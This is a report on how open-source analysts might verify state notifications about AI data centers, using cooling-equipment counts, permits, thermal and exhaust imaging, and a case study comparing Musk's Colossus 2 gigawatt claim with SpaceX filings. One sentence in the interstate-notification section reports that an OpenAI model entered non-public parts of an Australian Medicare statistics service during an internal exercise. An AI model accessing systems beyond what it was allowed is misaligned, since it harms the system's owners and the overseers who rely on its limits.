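# Open-source intelligence analysts as independent checkers of frontier AI claims

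## What the analysts do and what a notification would ask of them

Open-source intelligence is analysis of material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings and news reports. Private researchers have used it for decades to monitor nuclear and missile sites. More recently, research groups, consultancies and journalists have used it to estimate how large the data centers that train and run advanced AI are, when they will be ready and who owns them. Such analysts might also help governments that distrust each other, by serving as neutral parties who confirm or contradict what one state tells another about its AI development.

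Suppose State A tells State B, under an agreement between them, that an AI data center with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts began operating at a given place on March 1. B will not rely on A's documents alone, since A chose which ones to hand over. B may have its own spy satellites, but to accuse A of lying using them, it would have to release secret images or ask everyone else to trust it, and A would dispute the images anyway. So B looks for evidence that comes from neither government.

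A's message is a notification, meaning a statement one state makes to another, by agreement, that a specified event has happened or will happen. B wants corroboration, which is evidence from a separate source that makes the claim more likely to be true but falls short of proof. Such evidence might come from outside analysts, who work from open sources and belong to neither a government nor the company under study.

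### Interstate notification as of December 2026

The exchange between A and B is imaginary. By early December 2026 no two states had publicly agreed to notify each other about AI data centers, training runs or new models. The closest was a September agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and there was no public sign that the channel was in use.

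Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments discussed the idea. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposed system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that threaten national security, and named mistrust among the obstacles. A few days later both governments announced the channel. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), shows the two official texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents" and the White House of "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had nonetheless ended without a formal AI agreement.

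Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November 10 speech that the United States and China expected to share good practice on testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for prompt alerts about serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. The same article cited Christopher LaRoche's warning, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

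Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks but does not mention the incident channel. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

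Even a working incident channel would differ a good deal from the exchange between A and B, because its notifications would be about events inside computers. EconoTimes mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. No satellite image would have shown this, so an outside analyst would have had to wait for the company or the victim to disclose it. Outside analysts have a better chance of checking a new data center, because it is a very large physical object that its builders cannot easily hide.

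### What a data center is and how to state its size

A frontier data center is one of the largest sites where companies keep the specialized chips that train and run the most capable AI models. It consists of long halls full of computers, along with the substations, generators and cooling machinery that keep them running. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that maintains a public database of such sites, counts nearby buildings (usually less than 10 km apart) as one data center if they run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or operator. That rule is sensible for a database, but a treaty would need a stricter one. Otherwise, a state could split its chips between two sites 12 km apart and declare neither, if each was below the size that required notification.

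Analysts usually state a site's size as electrical capacity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment. Total facility power also includes what the site needs for cooling, lighting and conversion losses. Dividing total facility power by IT power gives the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power, so their combined peak PUE is about 1.3. At individual sites, total facility power exceeds IT power by 20 to 50 percent.

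A's message is therefore ambiguous, because the declared 1,000 MW could be IT power or total facility power. If it is IT power, the site may need up to 1,500 MW in total. If it is total facility power, the computers have between 670 and 830 MW. An electricity meter alone would not resolve the ambiguity, because average consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. An analyst could measure the site perfectly and still appear to contradict an honest declaration because A and the analyst meant different quantities.

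B probably cares about computing capacity, and electricity is also only a proxy for that. To measure capacity, analysts convert the many kinds of AI chip into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Power and computing capacity are only loosely related, as can be seen at the four largest sites in the United States by IT power. The last column divides the first figure by the second.

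| Site | IT power (MW) | Capacity (thousand H100e) | Watts per H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818 | 1,268 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112 | 851 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019 | 809 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769 | 827 |

To estimate a data center's computing capacity from its power, an analyst has to know which chips it uses, and those are hidden indoors. New Carlisle has the most power of any site in the database but ranks third in computing capacity. Amazon owns it and fits its data centers with its own Trainium chips, whereas Microsoft and xAI, the company that built Colossus 2, mostly use Nvidia's. An analyst who knew New Carlisle's power exactly but assumed it used the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate its capacity at about 1.2 million H100e, roughly 50% more than Epoch AI's figure.

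### Who the analysts are

Epoch AI, a nonprofit with open data, combines satellite images with permits and other local documents to estimate each data center's power, computing capacity and cost. It publishes the estimates and explains how it reached them. SemiAnalysis, a consultancy, sells companies a data center model that also draws on satellite images, but outsiders cannot inspect it. SynMax, a satellite analytics firm, turns images into data for paying clients.

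The Federation of American Scientists is an arms-control institute with long experience analyzing images of nuclear sites, and it has applied the same methods to AI. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes which parts of a data center an analyst can recognize from above and how easy they are to misidentify. The study's author had earlier worked on Epoch AI's data center project and built on information the project's members had collected, so agreement between the two organizations may not be independent corroboration.

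Newspapers and news sites make up the last group. Business Insider, for instance, published satellite views of American data centers in October 2025. The Federation of American Scientists found that such articles lack the detail of traditional image analysis. That is a fair criticism of the image analysis, but reporters can also talk to builders, suppliers and neighbors, or ask a company a direct question and publish the answer.

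### Confirming, contradicting and finding

What B needs from the analysts depends on what A has said. The easiest job is to confirm a declared fact, because A has supplied the place, date and capacity, so the analyst knows where to look and what should be there. Images in which each pixel covers 50 centimeters on the ground are enough to identify many of the main features: a large hall with a pale, flat roof, a substation with its transformers, rows of backup generators, and clusters of cooling towers with round fans. Images taken over months show the order in which these features appeared. If everything fits the declaration, B has good reason to believe that a data center of roughly the stated size is there.

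Satellite images give less reason to believe that the site is operating. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that ordinary satellite images cannot show the chips. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who argued in late 2024 that it is hard to determine from images how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they draw. A finished hall may look much the same whether or not its chips have been installed.

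Contradicting a false declaration is harder, except in crude cases, such as when one good image shows a bare field where a working data center was declared. Usually the analyst must argue from the absence of some visible feature, which can have many innocent explanations. Substations may be indoors, particularly in hot, dry countries. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors too, and the power plant may be many miles away.

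Size is even harder to dispute. Epoch AI estimates IT power partly with a cooling model, a formula based on the type, number and size of visible cooling units. According to *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, from the news site 404 Media, Epoch's documentation warns that the true cooling capacity may be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. If the model gave 500 MW and the analyst had no other evidence, the analyst could not dispute any declaration between 250 and 1,000 MW. Where permits are public, they can narrow the range a great deal.

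The hardest task is finding a site that nobody declared. The analyst has no coordinates or description to work from, and a search that turns up nothing proves little unless it was close to complete. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and 44 percent by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More than half was still missing, even though most builders advertise their projects. A state hiding its computing capacity would presumably avoid announcements and might build several small sites instead of one large one. Epoch AI warns that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Some of these may occupy existing buildings in cities, where they are hard to identify from above.

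An analyst can find and measure a data center without learning what it is used for. AI developers rent computing capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret terms, so B may not be able to tell from the name on the permit whose models run inside. If A had declared that a particular laboratory had started to train a particular model, images of the building would barely help B check the claim.

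### Four tests of an outside estimate

How much weight B should give to an outside analyst depends first on the analyst's accuracy. Scoring accuracy requires ground truth, a reliable value that usually comes out later, such as the true capacity a company discloses or the exact number of turbines in a permit. Agreement between two analysts is not ground truth, since both may have made the same mistake. If no disclosure ever follows, even a careful, plausible estimate can't be scored.

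Timeliness matters more for AI than it did for missile silos. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a six-month-old figure for the largest site would be about 45 percent too low. An analyst who reaches the right answer a year after A's notification may produce a valuable historical record, but does not help B decide how to respond.

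A finding is reproducible if someone else, ideally a skeptic on the other side, can reach the same result from the same material. The raw images are easy to obtain. Commercial ones cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and some older or coarser ones are free. Access to the methods varies more. A government that doubts SemiAnalysis can buy its product but cannot necessarily rebuild it. Epoch AI publishes its method, although the Federation of American Scientists points out that the published version does not explain in detail how to read the images.

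Analysts' independence from the parties depends partly on nationality and money. Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis, SynMax and the Federation of American Scientists are all American organizations, which Beijing would notice before reading their analysis, and their funders and clients raise further questions. Independence also depends on where the analysts get their evidence. 404 Media recounts that Epoch AI at one point judged that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2. Epoch AI based this on the look of the turbines and the battery facility, and on earlier posts by Elon Musk, whose company was building the site. Using an owner's statements to estimate the size of a site is reasonable, but the resulting estimate cannot corroborate those statements if they are in dispute.

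## Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment

An analyst can estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment without relying on the owner's claims. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. A large AI data center needs so much cooling equipment that some of it usually stands on the roof or on the ground outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group counts and measures these machines, works out how much heat they can remove, and infers how much power the computers can draw.

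### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with company announcements, news, social media posts and other organizations' databases, which may name only a city or county. After The New York Times alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, the team scanned images of Madison County and found a large area of newly cleared land. It recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. This method works when someone has published a hint about the location and the builder reuses its designs.

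From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a substation at the same site. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a huge hall surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that cooling is the most distinctive of these features, but only above a certain size. A 10 MW data center, enough for about 10,000 H100s, fits on roughly 2,000 square meters yet needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers. That is unusual for such a small building, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1 MW, the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. At 100 kW, everything fits into a 12-meter container with nothing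 unusual outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their 10 MW limit depends on this single analysis. The result also does not show how many ordinary buildings such a classifier would flag by mistake, which would matter a great deal when searching a whole country.

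Once the team has a location, it uses older images to date the construction. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten meters, are frequent enough to show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. The start of operation is harder to date. *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's profile of a Google site in Nebraska, dates the second building's start of operation to November 19, 2024, because the roof had been complete for eight months and the cooling towers looked just finished. According to the same timeline, the team was not confident that the building was running until April 21, 2025. If a state had declared any start date in those five months, analysts could hardly have disproved it from the images alone.

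### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate power from pictures of cooling equipment. It found that how much heat a unit can remove depends strongly on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Each type of unit needs its own formula, because a cooling tower evaporates water and has a few large fans, while an air-cooled chiller blows air over coils and has many small ones. Counting the small fans requires images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

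The analyst identifies the type, estimates the capacity of one unit, counts the units and then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

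Google's Omaha site provides the best-documented check of the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these measurements the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document states the capacity in a different way, as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, a unit equal to 15,000 British thermal units per hour or 4,396 watts. The conversion goes as follows:

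144,480 gallons per minute / 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by about half a percent, which is impressive for an estimate based on fan size, but the comparison tests only the first step, from fans to cooling capacity. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW implies between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI puts the IT power of each Omaha building at only 79 MW, and the site's profile does not explain the gap. Google may have installed far more cooling than its computers need, or Epoch AI may have given more weight to other evidence. An analyst who had only the images would have estimated the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's published figure.

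### From megawatts to chips

Computing capacity requires another conversion, and here the images help much less. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips with this formula:

Chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for one AI chip. The server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, multiplying the two overheads gives about 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt of chip power.

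Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that Oracle equips for OpenAI, is an example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 MW of IT power for each building and about 50,000 chips for the first, or 2,060 watts per chip. Dividing by 1.74 leaves roughly 1,180 watts for the chip itself. To get H100-equivalents (H100e), the analyst adds up the chips' peak 8-bit performance and divides by that of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The eight buildings together have a peak of 2.02 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, or about 1.02 million H100e.

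Even a disclosed chip count can be ambiguous, because a GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips. A company that announces 50,000 GB200s might mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources usually mean the smaller number, but Epoch checks other sources in each case.

When nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from who was buying which chips at the time, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after sale. Omaha, where all the buildings have the same estimated power, shows how much depends on this inference.

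| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power (MW) | Capacity (thousand H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 | 111 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 | 304 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 | 401 |

The third building has almost three times the computing capacity of the first, and the projected fifth has ten times. These differences come from assumptions about which generation of its own chips Google installs in each building, not from the satellite images. If Google moved new chips into the first building, its capacity could rise severalfold without any change visible from a satellite.

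### Six estimates for one building at Abilene

Epoch AI tries not to rely on cooling alone. In the United States, the best alternative is often air quality permits, which data centers need because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permits state how many generators a site will have and how powerful each is. Builders often install enough backup to cover a site's peak demand, so the generators' total capacity gives a second estimate of the site's power. This method is getting less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than they would need to cover peak demand.

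Epoch AI had six sources for the power of a single building at Abilene. Some were direct reports of capacity, while others came from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. Across eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

A later disclosure supports the choice. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, exactly the IT power that Epoch AI uses. But Crusoe, which built the campus, had already reported the same figure, and Epoch AI had seen it. The agreement shows that the two companies gave consistent numbers and that Epoch AI was right to trust them. It is only weak evidence of how well the team would have done from images alone, which B would need to know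 if it suspected both companies of repeating a false figure.

Part of Abilene's current total is also an extrapolation. The 824 MW in the database includes 206 MW for Buildings 7 and 8, which Epoch AI assumed were operating by November 1. Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI added the seven months it thought Building 3 had taken from that point to start operating. Elsewhere the same timeline dates Building 3's start to late May, which would make it eight months. Extrapolating is a sensible way to keep a database up to date, but an analyst asked to confirm a notification would have to separate what the images show from what Epoch AI has projected.

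### The misread equipment at Fairwater

The cooling model failed badly at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook the machines outside for evaporative cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5 GW. Epoch AI judged this unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. The error was large because evaporating water removes heat far more effectively than blowing air does. Each cooling tower fan at Omaha accounts for about 15 MW of cooling, far more than any dry fan of similar size.

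Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building at 369 MW of IT power, so the original result was three to four times too high, depending on whether 1.5 GW meant total or IT power. The cooling model is no longer listed as a basis for the Wisconsin estimate, which draws on company disclosures, regulatory filings, likely chip types and images. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* does list the cooling model for the sister site in Georgia, along with drone images, which can show equipment from the side.

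Epoch AI caught the error because the answer, 1.5 GW for one building, was absurd. A smaller error of the same kind, such as an estimate of 600 MW for a 400 MW building, might have gone unnoticed. The regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, and a hurried analyst might even have taken that number as independent confirmation of the 1.5 GW estimate, although it covered the company's whole load in the area.

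### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives several error figures, some of which justify more trust in its estimates than others. The widest range, from half to twice the prediction, is based on product specifications and allows for different ways of running the equipment. Images do not show settings such as fan speed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another value for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value.

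That range probably understates the model's error. Epoch AI discloses in a note that the largest error was originally higher, and that it then tuned the model using the same reference values along with theoretical considerations, so the match is partly a result of the tuning. A fairer test would fix the model and then score it on sites not used in the tuning. Many of the reference values are also estimates themselves, including IT power estimated from the number of chips. Epoch AI obtained a true cooling capacity in only two cases, presumably including Omaha. Its estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect there, but two cases are very few, and cooling capacity must still be converted to IT power. If 79 MW is right for an Omaha building, the IT power calculated from its cooling equipment is too high by much more than 18 percent.

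A broader figure in the same note is more useful. An IT power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value about 80 percent of the time. Suppose A truthfully declares 1,000 MW of IT power. The estimate should fall between about 710 and 1,400 MW four times out of five. One honest declaration in five would still produce an estimate outside that range, so B could treat such a result as a reason to ask questions but hardly as proof of a lie. These odds assume the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly.

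Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) states that the group could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining images with permits and hardware specifications. That seems fair when the documents are good, but estimates from images alone are less precise. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's energy calculations for the first Colossus data center in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published expected capacity of 300 MW, but it would also have included many false figures.

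### What images leave out

The cooling model doesn't work for buildings without visible cooling equipment. Amazon Web Services' standard halls have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building. For now the exception matters because Amazon owns some of the largest AI data centers, including New Carlisle. A government that wanted to thwart outside analysts could also copy these halls, though it would lose some efficiency or density.

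Visible cooling equipment shows how much heat a data center can remove, but the actual amount may be much lower. Researchers estimating electricity use therefore have to assume a ratio of average consumption to capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 large American sites and assumes in its central scenario that average consumption is 58 percent of a site's total electrical capacity. Because the study has no measurements of this ratio at individual sites, it reports results for four scenarios. It also cannot separate AI from ordinary computing at a given site, because operators do not publish the mix.

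Which company uses a data center is often uncertain too. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative and describes OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users of Fairwater Wisconsin.

Because of such gaps, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz concluded in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still useful for independently checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for roughly estimating capacity.

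The two positions are closer than they sound. Heim and Pilz still look right about chips, as the Omaha table illustrates, because Epoch AI's chip estimates rely much more on sales data and disclosures than on pictures. The later work has weakened their case on power. An analyst who identifies the cooling correctly can often estimate a site's IT capacity to within a factor of 1.4, which is enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 1,000 MW one but doesn't show how much power the site actually uses. The Federation suggests that analysts could photograph the foundations before the roof goes on and estimate how many rows of racks the builder has planned, but it has not tested this method against a known chip count.

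### Heat and exhaust as signs of use

Thermal images might show whether a finished data center is running, since working chips warm the cooling equipment. In the most detailed public attempt at an AI site, SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Abilene in late 2025 and found that all the heat exchangers at the first two buildings were warm. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* calls this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads", and contrasts it with electrical connection records, which may show only that a building has power.

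The images are good evidence that equipment inside was producing heat, but calling them "definitive" goes too far. SynMax predicts that the next two buildings will show intermittent or partial heat during testing, before they enter full service, so a warm heat exchanger could mean a test. The heat also doesn't show what the chips are computing. SynMax's figure of 120 MW per building is a stated capacity, not an estimate derived from the heat.

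The case shows how loosely people use the word "operational". SynMax cites an industry database that lists both buildings as online on July 31, 2025, and Crusoe announced that the facility was live on September 30. Epoch AI dates full operation of the second building to December 24, weeks after SynMax reported heat across that building's cooling equipment. All of these dates could be right if chips came online in stages. A notification that a site "began operating" would need to include how much of the site was running.

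A can also refuse to let B fly drones. A satellite needs no permission, so thermal images from orbit would be more useful between rivals. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels, and said it distinguished active parts of the site from dormant ones. However, the site mines bitcoin. SatVu did not name the facility, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a mine that uses about 700 MW. The image was also old. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, it came from the company's first satellite, whose camera had since failed.

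SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that such images can reveal when a data center goes live, often days or weeks before an announcement. It gives no error rate and names no AI site where anyone has checked the claim. SatVu's second satellite, launched in March 2026, may make a real test possible. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the satellite's first images, of two refineries and a gas plant. The satellite photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, so the general idea is plausible. B would want to see a series of thermal images of an AI data center compared with its metered power, but nobody appeared to have published one by early December 2026.

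Coarser satellite data can detect some warming around data centers, but it is a poor guide to their activity. A study reported by the design magazine Dezeen found that land surfaces immediately around large AI data centers were about 2°C warmer on average, and up to 9.1°C warmer in the most extreme cases. Clearing vegetation and laying concrete can also warm the ground, so this warming could begin before the chips start running.

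Exhaust gas has so far provided a better quantitative test than heat. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes North America, to measure pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. The researchers checked their technique against emissions monitors at seven American power plants, whereas the thermal images have no comparable ground truth. At the data center, emissions rose later than installed turbine capacity, which suggests that the operator was running only some of the turbines. The technique suits sites that run their own gas turbines without the catalytic equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides, so an operator could defeat it by installing that equipment or drawing power from the grid.

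## Company announcements tested against images: Colossus 2, Ajman and the Memphis turbines

Companies sometimes announce milestones before reaching them, and outside analysts can check those claims. The most informative case is Colossus 2, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's xAI began building in early 2025. Its owner later had to publish figures for investors, so we can compare both Musk's announcement and the analysts' estimates with those figures.

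### The chillers and the gigawatt

xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025. By August 22 the site had 119 air-cooled chillers, according to a count by Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, an article for the consultancy SemiAnalysis. They put the cooling capacity at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a dated history of the site, lists 121 chillers on September 8 and also estimates 200 MW. The nearly identical counts suggest that analysts can reproduce each other's tallies of large outdoor machines. The matching megawatts are weaker evidence, since both groups may have relied on the same product specifications.

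On January 17, 2026, Musk posted on X that Colossus 2 was operational and the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", with an upgrade to 1.5 GW due in April. He did not say what the gigawatt figure measured. Some news sites repeated the claim as fact. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported that xAI had passed 1 GW, and Teslarati called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt-scale training cluster.

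Epoch AI contradicted Musk two days later, writing that the site was running but would probably not reach 1 GW until May. It said the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. The post appears in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, which gives the visible cooling capacity as 350 MW.

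Musk's claim was only slightly ahead of Epoch AI's own forecast from November 2025, which was that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February. New images probably changed Epoch AI's mind. Its history of the site includes an image from January 13, four days before Musk's post, that shows one array of large dry coolers almost complete and two more under construction.

Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have replied to Epoch AI. The 3DTested article includes an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that the launch might be phased, but this is not a company statement.

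The site's power supply is a separate reason to doubt the gigawatt claim. Colossus 2 had no grid power as late as May 2026, according to Cleanview, an energy data company. All its electricity came from gas turbines in Southaven, just across the state border in Mississippi. Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, reports 27 turbines in January and 60 in June, citing court filings that include the company's own. The 60 turbines could generate at least 1,445 MW.

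If the January turbines were of average size, they could supply about 650 MW. Even if they were all 35 MW machines, like the seven SemiAnalysis had seen running the previous September, they could supply 945 MW, and some of that would go to cooling.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. Its registration statement became public on May 20, according to Analysys Mason's *SpaceX IPO* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on June 1. Investors can sue over false statements in these filings, so the figures in them deserve more trust than a post on X, though they still come from the company itself.

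According to SpaceX, the first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", and the second has 110,000 of the newer GB300s and 220 MW. The company expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 GB300s and more than 400 MW once it was fully operational. It reported a combined total of about 1.0 GW on March 31, 2026, for Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1.

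Musk claimed a gigawatt for Colossus 2 in January, but ten weeks later SpaceX needed both data centers to reach that figure. SpaceX's two clusters and the minimum for the next phase add up to 440,000 chips, fewer than even the 550,000 that Epoch AI had used as its yardstick. The filing therefore supports Epoch AI's main point.

It also matches the SemiAnalysis figure of 110,000 chips for the first cluster, published eight months earlier. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave that number without a calculation, so they may also have drawn on industry contacts or Musk's posts. At about 1,900 watts each, the "processors" in the filing must be single chips, because the two chips in a GB200 superchip would together need more than 2,300 watts.

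### Comparing like with like

The megawatt figures in this dispute measure different things. Because of the cooling overhead, 350 MW of cooling supports somewhat less than 350 MW of IT power. SpaceX's "compute power" excludes cooling and power losses. Epoch AI interprets the term as the power of the chips' servers, excluding other computing equipment in the building. Epoch AI's own IT power figures are about 14 percent higher.

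The table converts each figure to IT power at Colossus 2, assuming a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.4. It adds 14 percent to SpaceX's numbers and allows for Musk having meant either IT power or total facility power. For the last row, it subtracts the 340 MW of IT power that Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives for the older site.

| Date | Source | Figure as published | IT power at Colossus 2 (MW) |
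| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | 200 MW of cooling | 140–200 |
| January 17, 2026 | Musk | 1 GW, measure not stated | 710–1,000 |
| January 19, 2026 | Epoch AI | 350 MW of cooling | 250–350 |
| Not stated | SpaceX, first cluster | 210 MW of compute power | 240 |
| Not stated | SpaceX, first two clusters | 430 MW of compute power | 490 |
| March 31, 2026 | SpaceX, both sites | 1.0 GW of compute power | about 800 |

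On this scale, the August estimate of 200 MW of cooling looks less accurate than its closeness to the filing's 210 MW suggests, because a cluster with 210 MW of compute power needs about 240 MW of cooling or more. Unless xAI added chillers before it switched on the whole cluster, the analysts underestimated the cooling capacity by at least 16 percent. That is a respectable result for counting cooling units in satellite images, and it is within the cooling model's usual error.

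The filing can't show whether 350 MW was right for January, because SpaceX doesn't say when each cluster came online. If only the first cluster was running, the visible cooling was sufficient. If the second was running too, the site had about 490 MW of IT power and Epoch AI's figure was much too low. SpaceX reports bringing the second cluster online in 64 days. If those days began on October 19, when Epoch AI believes the first cluster was running, the second came online on December 22, almost four weeks before Musk's post. Epoch AI instead dates the second cluster to April 6, when an image showed the first array of dry coolers in operation. Whichever date is right, Colossus 2 was far short of a gigawatt in January.

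The March figure is harder to reconcile with the images. It implies about 800 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's figure for a week later is only 490 MW. Southaven still had 27 turbines on March 24, probably too few to power 800 MW of computers and their cooling. The most likely explanation is that SpaceX counts every installed chip, whether or not it is running. If so, xAI had installed many chips before it could run them.

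Musk's post can be read more charitably. SpaceX's glossary describes Colossus 2 as part of a "gigawatt-scale" cluster, a term it defines as covering facilities "designed to" generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more. A half-built site could meet that definition. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together may also have come close to a gigawatt or passed it. Their total facility power in January, with a peak PUE of 1.4, comes to about 810 MW if only the first cluster was running and about 1,160 MW if both were. But Musk named Colossus 2, and readers of his post had no reason to include a second data center.

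Epoch AI has since built the filing into its figures for Colossus 2, so the current figures are not further confirmation. It now lists 946 MW of IT power, which depends on SpaceX having completed the next phase, and the filing describes that completion only as expected. Epoch AI concluded that this had happened by June 15, partly because its calculations gave about 850 MW based on cooling and about 900 MW based on turbines.

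Those calculations are useful because they come from images, but they are too imprecise to show on their own whether xAI had finished. With three quarters of the next phase running, Colossus 2 would have had about 830 MW of IT power, which is closer to the cooling estimate than 946 MW is.

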